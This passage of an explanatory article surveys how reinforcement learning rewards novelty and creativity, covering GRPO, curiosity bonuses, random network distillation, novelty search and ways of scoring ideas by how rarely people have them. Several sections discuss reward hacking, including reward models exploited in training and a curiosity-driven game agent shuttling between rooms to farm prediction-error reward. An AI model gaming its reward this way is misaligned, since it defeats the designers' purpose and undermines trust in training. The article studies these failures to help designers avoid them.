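# Defining and rewarding novelty or creativity in reinforcement learning

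## What creativity means as a training goal

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training a system to write original stories or propose unexpected molecules therefore requires a scoring rule for creativity. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what creativity means. Most of their definitions require a creative thing to be both new and good, but leave much about both requirements unspecified. Developers have to settle those details before training starts.

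### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, describe the standard set-up as a loop. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far and an action adds one token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole output, so we can treat the policy as a probability distribution over outputs. Training raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others.

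Any procedure that returns a number can serve as the reward, such as a test suite for a program, a human rating, or a distance from a list of known molecules. This flexibility is appealing for creativity because nobody has a simple equation for it. But Franceschelli and Musolesi note the problem of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

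In reinforcement learning, this failure is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. The definition distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. So a designer should assume that the proxy is hackable in principle and ask how badly it fails in a particular training run.

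How easily a model can exploit a reward depends on how the reward is computed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model with simple rules that checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran code against test cases. The company avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict a rating, for reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited in large-scale training. It did use reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Creativity mostly belongs with the general requests because it has no answer key. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists "objective compression", which means reducing a many-sided human aim to a single score, among the causes of reward hacking.

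### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, and researchers have since used it to train for creativity. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, and the scoring rule gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each output then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

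Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor for sleep, and four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. The two answers that scored 0.4 lose probability even though their rewards were positive, because an advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If all four answers had scored 0.9, their advantages would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

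GRPO also limits policy changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much one update can improve the objective by changing an output's probability. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually a copy from earlier in training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To train its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs per question, set the penalty's weight to 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

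Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes as a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the effect with a group of eight outputs that splits 7–1. If rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, that group's standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples each reward's distance from the mean. In a group that splits 4–4, it only doubles the distance. A variant called Dr. GRPO fixes this by removing the division.

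If the novelty rewards for the four sleep metaphors differed by only a tenth as much, at 0.47, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.55, standard GRPO would still compute the same advantages. If the scoring rule is noisy at the second decimal place, standard GRPO therefore gives that noise as much weight as it gave the larger differences, while Dr. GRPO would give the best answer an advantage of only 0.05.

### New, good and perhaps surprising

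Psychologists most often define creativity as a combination of originality and effectiveness, the terms Runco and Jaeger use in their 2012 review of the definition's history. In place of "effective", other writers say "useful", "fit" or "appropriate to the task at hand". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this definition is so widely accepted that psychologists call it the standard definition. It is usually traced to Kant, who required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original because there can be "original nonsense".

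What Kant called original nonsense is easy to produce. A random string of 100 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, is one of about $10^{143}$ possibilities, so it has almost certainly never been written before. A reward for novelty alone would be close to its maximum on such strings, and training on it would push a policy toward producing them. Boden (2009) makes a similar point about combining ideas in *Computer Models of Creativity*. A computer can combine stored concepts in new ways indefinitely, but it is difficult to generate and prune the combinations so that many are worth having.

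Rewarding value alone has the opposite problem. If a smooth, competent comparison of sleep to a warm blanket earns the top score every time, nothing in the reward shifts probability toward other answers. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models for creativity, explicitly says that neither an incoherent departure from the usual answers nor a polished restatement of a common idea is creative.

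Boden, a philosopher who worked on computer models of the mind, adds surprise to the list. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she distinguishes three kinds. An idea may be statistically unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking although nobody had noticed that the style allowed it. Or it may look impossible until someone changes the rules, as when the chemist Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring while chemists thought organic molecules were open strings. Only the statistical kind translates directly into a probability that a reward could use, but an output that breaks a rule fruitfully can be just as improbable as one that merely breaks it.

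A later account in psychology ties surprise to value itself. It defines a creative outcome as "implausible utility": the idea proves useful, and informed people did not expect it to. The account multiplies utility by learning, where learning is the KL divergence between beliefs about the idea's utility before and after the world has tested it. If both beliefs are bell curves, with means $m_0$ and $m_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, then

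$$\text{learning} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(m_1 - m_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

If a test halves the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 and the expected utility does not change, learning is about 0.32. If the expected utility also changes by 3, learning is about 4.8, nearly all of it from the last term. An unexpected failure produces as much learning as an equally unexpected success, but multiplying by utility removes the failure's contribution.

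This account and the standard definition can lead to different judgments. Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, pairing them into fifty sums of 101, meets the standard definition because it is useful and most people overlook it. But it involves little learning, because anyone who hears it sees at once that it works. Continental drift, which geologists disbelieved for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, scores high under both. A designer who prefers implausible utility must assess every output before and after testing it. That is feasible when a program can run the test in seconds, but impractical for a scientific theory that takes forty years to vindicate.

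The implausible-utility account builds on an earlier formula that has a term that is easier to estimate. The earlier formula multiplies utility by $(1-p)$ and $(1-v)$, where $p$ is the probability that anyone would have proposed the idea and $v$ is how sure people already were of its usefulness. An idea's availability, meaning how likely an existing community of people is to come up with it, is a version of $p$.

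Some philosophers reject the condition that a creative thing must have value, usually by pointing to ingenious crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Berys Gaut's reply that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can be good as a method of torture without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and hold that even a torture device that doesn't work may be creative. Gaut's version is the workable one for training, because a reward can be based on how well an output meets the standard of its task. However, a high creativity score would then not guarantee that the output is harmless.

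### New relative to what?

Boden calls an idea P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if it is also new in history. Newton's calculus would have been P-creative even if Leibniz had invented calculus first, because Newton did not know of Leibniz's work. Most P-creative ideas have occurred to someone before.

To reward novelty in training, a designer has to choose a reference set, meaning the outputs, texts, ideas or people against which an output counts as new. This set has to be narrower than "the person" or "history". For example, Boden discusses a line from *Macbeth* in which sleep "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". If a language model is asked for a metaphor and responds with the image of sleep mending a frayed sleeve, whether that is new depends on which of five reference sets the designer picks.

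- The policy's own past outputs. The image is new once, and a repeat earns nothing. REINVENT, a system that generates molecules, works this way: Franceschelli and Musolesi describe its memory of the good molecular scaffolds it has already produced, which it uses to avoid producing them again.
- Other samples from the same model for the same prompt. The image is new as long as the rest of the group talks about blankets. This set changes with every update, so an answer can lose its novelty because its neighbours moved towards it.
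- The outputs of a frozen model. The image is new if an unchanging copy of the model would rarely produce anything like it. This is cheap and stable, but if the KL penalty uses the same frozen model, the designer is paying the policy to leave a place and charging it for going.
- A body of text. If the collection includes *Macbeth*, the image is old. This comes closest to H-creativity, and it depends entirely on what the collection contains.
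- A population of people. The image is new if few people would offer it when given the same request. Many have read the play, but perhaps not many would think of the line, so an idea can be old in print and still rare in people's heads.

Albalak and colleagues use P-creativity and compare each response with those of a frozen model. Their first reason is that historical novelty is nearly impossible to verify outside special cases such as open mathematical conjectures, whereas a model's earlier behaviour is easy to record. They also argue that as models absorb more of what humanity has written, an idea that is new to a model is increasingly likely to be new to everyone.

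The practical reason is persuasive, but the other needs care because what a model has read differs from what it usually writes. A frozen model trained on all of Shakespeare may still offer the metaphor "blanket" in every sample, so a metaphor copied from Shakespeare would earn full marks for novelty. Maria Kronfeldner, a philosopher surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would not call that copy creative, though she would call Newton creative, because she requires that the maker did not copy the idea. A designer who cares about copying has to compare outputs with existing text as well as with the model's usual outputs.

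### Novelty and diversity

Novelty is how far one output lies from the reference set, while diversity is how far a system's outputs lie from one another. A system can easily have one without the other. In a simple example, every output has a position on a line, all the reference outputs are at 0, and three systems each produce four outputs.

| System | Positions of its outputs | Novelty (average distance from 0) | Diversity (average distance between pairs) |
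|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| C | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 2.3 |

System A repeats one unusual answer. System B varies its answers but stays close to the usual ones. For example, it might compare sleep to a blanket, a quilt, a duvet and an eiderdown. System C gives answers that are both unusual and varied, which is what most people would want from a creative system, provided the answers are also good. A novelty reward becomes a diversity reward when the reference set consists of the model's other samples, and it then does not distinguish B from C.

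Albalak and colleagues base their definition of a creative system on quality and "deviation", their term for novelty. They discard every response that falls below a threshold for either property, then measure how much the remaining responses vary, so variety among bad or ordinary answers does not count. They also warn of a "creative paradox", in which rewarding a successful output makes it more likely to recur.

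The designer of a creativity reward has to specify a reference set, a measure of distance from it, and a measure of value. In *Creative Priming*, the reference set is a batch of the frozen model's responses to the same prompt. To measure distance, a separate network turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the angle between two vectors shows how much the responses differ. A reward model measures value by scoring the response against the original prompt.

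## When novelty needs a reward of its own

A designer can reward only the quality of results, with no separate reward for novelty. If the best results are unusual, training will find them and make them more likely, and the designer doesn't have to choose a reference set or a distance measure. A separate reward for novelty helps when good results are rare or hard to recognise, but it also gives the policy another score to exploit.

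### The case for paying only for results

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk on creativity and discovery in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said discovery requires a system to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation) and keep what works (selective retention). He argues that "ordinary" generative AI produces variants without testing them, so any good new idea is soon lost. The test can be a person picking the best of several images, or a check of whether a game ends in checkmate, a proof is valid or a program runs. He considers several systems with such a test truly creative, including the Go program AlphaGo and the programming assistant Claude Code.

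The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of this argument but argues that Sutton's own counterexamples weaken his conclusion about language models. Claude Code is a language model with tools for running code, so developers can evidently add the missing evaluation. The dispute is fairly narrow, because Sutton exempts language models that have verifiers or reinforcement learning. His argument explains why a system needs evaluation, but a designer can't tell from it whether the policy will produce enough variation without a reward for doing so.

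AlphaGo is the best-known case of a reward for winning producing a novel move. DeepMind trained the program first on human games and then through play against versions of itself, with no bonus for originality. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move astonished commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play that move about once in 10,000 times. The move counted as new relative to human players because it was both strong and rare, and the reward for winning was enough to find it. Go is unusually well suited to this approach because one side wins every game of self-play, so the reward always carries some information.

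The AI proofs of 2026 are harder to use as evidence because the accounts cited here don't describe the rewards that trained the models. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). In December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. These proofs show that AI can produce new and correct mathematics, but leave open whether a reward for correctness was enough to produce them.

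### A word game with no novelty term

A study of the word-association game Codenames gives more direct evidence. One player sees which words on a board are targets and offers a one-word clue, and teammates who can't see the targets guess which words the clue refers to. "Platform", for example, could link chair, altar and stage. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 language models on a simplified version of the game. A frozen judge model received each clue and made guesses, which earned the reward

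$$r = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

where $T$ is the set of targets, $N$ the other words on the board, and $G$ the guesses. If a board has four targets and four other words, and the judge finds three targets but also picks one wrong word, the clue earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The models also practised guessing, under the same formula.

This reward gives no bonus for an unusual clue, and many of the boards don't require one. At three of the four difficulty levels, all the targets came from a single topic. If the targets are tide, wave and salt, the clue "ocean" may well earn the maximum reward.

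After 230 updates with a variant of GRPO, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, mostly by small amounts. The creativity rating of its five-sentence stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86, while the rating for its unusual uses of everyday objects fell from 3.37 to 3.35. The smaller models improved more at reasoning, but they produced fewer different words on a diversity test, in which each model was asked 100 times for ten words as unlike one another as possible.

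| Model size (parameters) | Different words before | Different words after | AIME 2024 problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 201 | 101 | 13 → 17 of 30 |
| 4 billion | 158 | 106 | 20 → 21 of 30 |
| 8 billion | 259 | 283 | 24 → 20 of 30 |

AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a change of four is weak evidence. Deshpande and colleagues speculate that small models earn reward by becoming precise on problems newly within their reach, while a larger model already solves those and gains by searching more widely. They ran no control to separate the effect of the word game from that of reinforcement learning in general, and language models rated many of the creativity tests. Still, the same reward widened one model's vocabulary and roughly halved another's, so a designer can't assume that rewarding results will produce novelty.

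### Where results are not enough

The shrinking vocabularies are evidence that training on correctness can narrow a model's output, which Deshpande and colleagues call a known side effect. Under GRPO, this can happen when two clues both earn the maximum reward but the policy samples one of them slightly more often. GRPO then reinforces that clue more often, so the policy samples it even more, and the equally good alternative gradually disappears. This may not matter to someone who needs one correct answer, but it does matter to someone who wants many different solutions. One remedy is to give extra reward to correct solutions that are rare.

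Rewarding results also fails when success is too rare to learn from. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers at a time, only about one group in 625 will contain a success. In every other group the rewards are identical, so the advantages are zero. Deshpande and colleagues discarded such groups and sampled again, up to ten batches per step. That works when uniform groups are occasional, but it would take a lot of compute here.

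The video game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example of this difficulty because rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent acting at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps.

A third kind of task has no checkable answer. A judge can rate metaphors for sleep, for example, but may keep giving higher scores to familiar ones, such as comparing sleep to a blanket. Albalak and colleagues therefore add a bonus for distance from a frozen model's responses.

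In Montezuma's Revenge, novelty is a means of finding the points, so a novelty bonus can fade once the agent has found them. But when a user asks for an original metaphor, novelty is part of the request, so the bonus has to last throughout training. Most research on novelty rewards began with problems like the one in Montezuma's Revenge, under the name of curiosity.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

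In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a model that predicts what it will observe next, and using the model's prediction error as a reward. A large error suggests an unfamiliar situation, so the agent learns to seek out what it can't yet predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) adds that this soon ran into a problem in environments with randomness, and that Schmidhuber responded by rewarding errors that fall over time.

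The standard illustration of the problem is a television that shows random images. Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, and it can either walk down a corridor or watch the television.

1. At first both are unfamiliar, so both produce large errors and large rewards.
2. As the agent revisits the corridor, the model learns what it looks like. The error shrinks, and the reward shrinks with it.
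3. At the television the next image doesn't depend on anything the model can observe, so the error stays high however long the model trains.
4. The training algorithm compares the two rewards and makes watching television more likely. The agent stops exploring.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this in a small experiment on a grid. Half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern on each visit. The best possible prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$ per pattern however long the model trains. Under one of Schmidhuber's two 1991 curiosity rewards, the model finished with an average error of 7.11 on the fixed half, about what it would get by answering 0.5 for every pixel, so it had learned essentially nothing about the predictable cells. Under the other reward, the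 error fell to 2.94.

Learning progress means the drop in error since the last visit. The following invented numbers compare it with a reward for the error itself.

| Visit | Corridor: error | Corridor: progress | Television: error | Television: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – | 7 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

By the fourth visit, a reward for error is seven times as large for the television as for the corridor. A reward for progress is zero for the television, and by the fifth visit it is also zero for the corridor, so the agent has to look for something else to learn.

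In practice, the error on a random image varies from one visit to the next, so a lucky guess looks like progress unless the designer averages over many visits. Burda and colleagues also point out that measuring how much a model improves on each new observation tends to take a lot of computation, which makes it hard to scale.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea to art, science and jokes. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) summarises the theory as saying that a pattern is beautiful to an agent that can compress it to a much shorter description, and interesting while the agent is still learning to compress it further. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by learning. A sequence of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store digit by digit, but perhaps 20 once the agent notices the pattern, so the agent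 earns 980 for the discovery and nothing for repeating it. A record of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits before and after learning, so the agent earns nothing for it, and would earn nothing for what Kant called original nonsense.

Sutton likes this kind of reward too. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai (金, 2026), he says that babies drop a toy once they have nothing more to learn from it. He thinks an agent that could measure its own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward would be a transformative design. So his emphasis on evaluation doesn't mean he would reward only external results.

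### Random network distillation

Later researchers looked for ways to avoid the television problem with less computation. One method, from Pathak and colleagues in 2017, predicts only the features of the scene that the agent can affect. This works when the television flickers by itself, but fails when the agent can change what it shows. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which agents in a virtual maze could change the channel on a television. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

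Burda and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses a network $f$ with random weights that never change. For each observation $x$, it outputs a vector of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce that vector from the agent's experience, and the remaining error is the bonus:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for observations like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The reference set is therefore the agent's own past. Because $f$ always gives the same output for the same image, the agent earns no reward just for being unable to predict which image comes next. It soon earns little from watching a television that cycles through a few pictures, though it could keep earning reward from one with an endless supply of new pictures.

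Burda and colleagues compared RND with a standard agent that received only the game's points and with an agent that also received a bonus for failing to predict the next observation.

| Game | Points only | Points + prediction error | Points + RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
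| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The RND bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In Pitfall! no agent found any positive reward, so searching for new observations does not guarantee finding useful ones.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the simulator itself created a noisy-television problem for the prediction-error agent. It sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through the door. The agent went back and forth between two rooms and collected reward from the prediction errors. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes such behaviour as reward hacking.

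RND also had problems. Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such danger. It also seldom learned to save keys for the last two doors of the first level, since opening an easier door gave an immediate reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the bonus disappears over time as the second network learns to imitate the first in general. This may be acceptable in a game, but a designer who wants original metaphors throughout training needs a novelty bonus that lasts.

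### Dropping the objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further with novelty search, an evolutionary method they introduced in 2008 and set out at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It ignores the goal during the search and selects whichever candidates behave least like the others. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones:

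$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Their main example is a robot in a maze. If the score is closeness to the exit, the search can get stuck in a dead end just behind the exit wall, because every route out first leads away from the exit. If the score is how far the robot's final position is from the positions in the archive, the dead end stops scoring well after a few visits, and the search spreads into the rest of the maze. This works partly because the maze's walls limit where the robot can end up, whereas a language model could keep producing new nonsense indefinitely.

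More recent systems keep the archive but add a way to judge what is worth saving. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes Go-Explore, which saves the states an agent reaches and later restarts from promising ones. Its designers first chose states with hand-written rules, such as preferring locations with few visits, and later used the language model GPT-4 instead. The GPT-4 version won 22 of 25 coin-collecting games. The four comparison methods won none, but they had no archive, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 chooses better than the old rules.

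A related system, OMNI-EPIC, writes new tasks for an agent and uses a language model to judge whether each is interesting. It generated more than 200 tasks before computing became too expensive. The computer scientist Jakob Foerster objects that a language model with fixed training data limits how inventive such a system can be. Julian Togelius, another computer scientist, thinks the models' conventionality may help, because it favours ideas that are "novel but not too novel".

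### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared curiosity rewards with human exploration. Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective. The researchers counted achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They also trained three kinds of agent from scratch for a million steps each, rewarding one for variety in the states it visited, another for reaching unfamiliar states (with RND as the measure of novelty), and the third for the achievements themselves.

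The adults outscored both kinds of curiosity-driven agent on every measure of exploration. The agents that used RND did about as well as the children but covered less of the map. The agents rewarded for achievements beat the other agents on most measures and matched the adults on achievements per game. When a designer can list the useful milestones in advance, rewarding them seems to work better than rewarding novelty.

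The agents rewarded for variety scored lowest of the three on Lidayan and colleagues' own measure of variety. That measure counted only differences the player could control, such as the contents of the inventory, while the reward also responded to details such as the exact positions of trees. The researchers compare this to the noisy television. For any novelty reward, the choice of which differences count may matter as much as the formula.

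People who explored well also tended to have more empowerment, which measures how much control a player has over what happens next:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the action $A$ provides about the next state $S'$. Four actions that each lead with certainty to a different state give 2 bits. If a television shows the same distribution of random images whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. This makes empowerment a promising reward, but the evidence is a correlation in a small sample. Lidayan and colleagues did not train an agent on it because it takes so much computation.

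Some agents explore without any curiosity reward. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports that in Craftax, a game built on Crafter, an agent with no novelty bonus was competitive with agents that had one. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding assistant a virtual body on a digital island and an instruction that mentioned no task or reward. The thirteen agents they ran took up activities of their own, which had common themes but developed differently from agent to agent. An assistant like this starts with a great deal of human knowledge, so it may need less encouragement to try things than a game agent that starts from nothing.

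### Choosing by type of task

A designer can often tell before training whether novelty needs its own reward by sampling perhaps 100 outputs per prompt from the untrained policy and scoring them. If one answer in 20 is correct, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer, and a reward for correctness alone gives the policy plenty to learn from. If none of the 100 is correct, that reward probably isn't enough.

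| Task | Reward to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, and the policy sometimes succeeds (code with tests) | Results only | Alternative solutions disappear |
| Checkable, but the policy almost never succeeds (a game with distant rewards) | Results plus known milestones, or a temporary novelty bonus if nobody can list them | The agent finds a noisy television |
| Not checkable, and the user wants something new (a metaphor, a story) | Novelty and value together | Original nonsense, or a judge with conventional taste |
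| Not checkable, and novelty is unwelcome (a summary) | Value only | Invented facts |

Whether a task needs a novelty reward can change during training. Once an agent in a difficult game begins to succeed regularly, its designer can remove the novelty bonus and train on the task reward alone. If a policy that solves its coding problems starts giving the same solution every time, and the user needs alternatives, the designer has a reason to start rewarding variety.

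## Scoring ideas by how likely people are to have them

A practical reason to use a population of people as the reference set is that a system helps people more by proposing good ideas they would have missed than by saving them some time on ideas they would soon have had anyway. An idea's availability (how likely people are to come up with it) is hard to estimate, especially if nobody has written the idea down. Psychologists estimate it by asking many people the same question and counting how many give each answer. More recent methods infer it from the record of who has published what.

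### Counting answers

In the Alternate Uses Task, a common creativity test, people list uses for an everyday object. The examiner counts how many people in the sample gave each use and awards more credit for rare ones. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* compares several scoring rules on hypothetical answers for a cardboard box, with an assumed sample of 143 people.

| Use for the box | Share of people | 1 minus share | Point for being the only one | Points by threshold |
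|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter for guinea pigs | 31.5% | 0.685 | 0 | 0 |
| Flowerpot | 10.5% | 0.895 | 0 | 1 |
| Lampshade | 4.9% | 0.951 | 0 | 2 |
| Sled | 2.8% | 0.972 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool to measure a room | 0.7% | 0.993 | 1 | 4 |

The rule that gives a point only to unique answers dates from 1965, and its results depend on sample size. Suppose 1% of people would think of a certain use. Someone who gives it in a sample of 20 has an 83% chance of being the only one. In a sample of 143 the chance is 24%, and in a sample of 1,000 it is close to zero. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, call this the "large sample penalty".

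Some psychologists use fixed thresholds instead, although Silvia and colleagues doubt that these solve the problem. In *It’s not who you know*, a study of children, a use for a paperclip earned two points if at most 1% of the children mentioned it and one point if 2–5% did. But estimating such small shares requires answers from many people. According to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, a researcher needs about 259 people for an 80% chance of confirming that a use with a true share of 2% falls below a 5% threshold. A designer with 1,000 training prompts would therefore need about 259,000 sets of human answers.

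The other known flaw is that bizarre answers are rare too. One hypothetical answer for the cardboard box is to feed it to your car. On frequency alone, this would earn four points, as many as using the box to measure a room, so the examiner has to exclude it by hand. Silvia and colleagues point out that this brings a subjective judgment into a supposedly objective score. Even among ordinary answers, more original ones tend to be less useful. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022) found a correlation of −0.56 between originality and usefulness ratings across people's answers.

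A designer might base the reward on counts by asking 300 people for a metaphor for sleep and setting the reward to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share who gave that metaphor. If 60 people say "blanket" and three say "a boat", "blanket" earns 1.6 and "a boat" earns 4.6. A metaphor nobody gave would earn an infinite reward, so the designer has to assign it a small share, such as 0.5/300, which gives 6.4.

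Shakespeare's image of sleep mending a frayed sleeve and a random string of letters could then both score 6.4. Counting how many people had each idea ranks common ideas well, but it can't rank ideas that nobody in the sample had, and the most creative ideas are likely to be among those. An idea missing from a sample of 300 could also be one that about 1% of people would have. To do better, the designer needs a model of how people come up with ideas.

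### Random walks through the literature

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built such a model for one simple kind of scientific idea, the claim that a material has a certain property or that a drug treats a certain disease. They assumed that a scientist is more likely to think of a claim if she has worked on both of the things it connects, or has worked with someone who has.

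They represented the literature as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many items. Each paper is a link that joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A random walk through the network imitates the way scientists come across ideas:

1. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed).
2. Choose at random a paper that mentions it.
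3. Choose an author or a material from that paper.
4. Choose another paper with that author or material, and continue for up to 20 steps.

In each walk, moving to an author stands for experience or conversation, and moving to a material stands for reading. Sourati and Evans generated 250,000 walks for each property from the previous five years of papers. They then deleted the authors from each walk and trained a word-embedding model on what remained, as if each walk were a sentence. This model gives similar vectors to items that often appear near each other. Their predictions were the 50 materials whose vectors were closest to the property's.

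The model used papers from before 2001 to rank about 100,000 compounds for three energy-related properties. By 2018, its predictions had matched published discoveries about twice as often as those of an earlier method that used only the papers' text. For about 4,000 drugs and 100 diseases, including information about authors raised precision by 43%. In a test that began in 2020, 38% of the drugs it proposed for COVID-19 entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only method.

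These figures measure what scientists went on to study. A drug counted as a success for COVID-19 once it entered a trial, even if the trial later failed. This suits a test of availability, though it would be a weakness in a test of which drugs work. The network also predicted who would make the discoveries. For two of the three energy-related properties, 40% of the 50 highest-ranked authors published a discovery the following year.

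Information about people accounted for only part of the improvement. A version that ignored authors still did much better than the text-only method, and for some heavily studied properties it did about as well as the full model. Including authors helped most when the literature was sparse.

### Steering away from the crowd

The same network can help a designer find ideas that scientists are unlikely to have. Sourati and Evans measured inaccessibility by the length of the shortest path between a material and a property in the network, and plausibility by how similar the two terms were in a model of the literature's language. They put both measures on a common scale and combined them with a weight $\beta$ that runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the method proposes the ideas most accessible to the experts, at 0 it ranks ideas by plausibility alone, and at 1 it proposes the least accessible ideas, however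 implausible.

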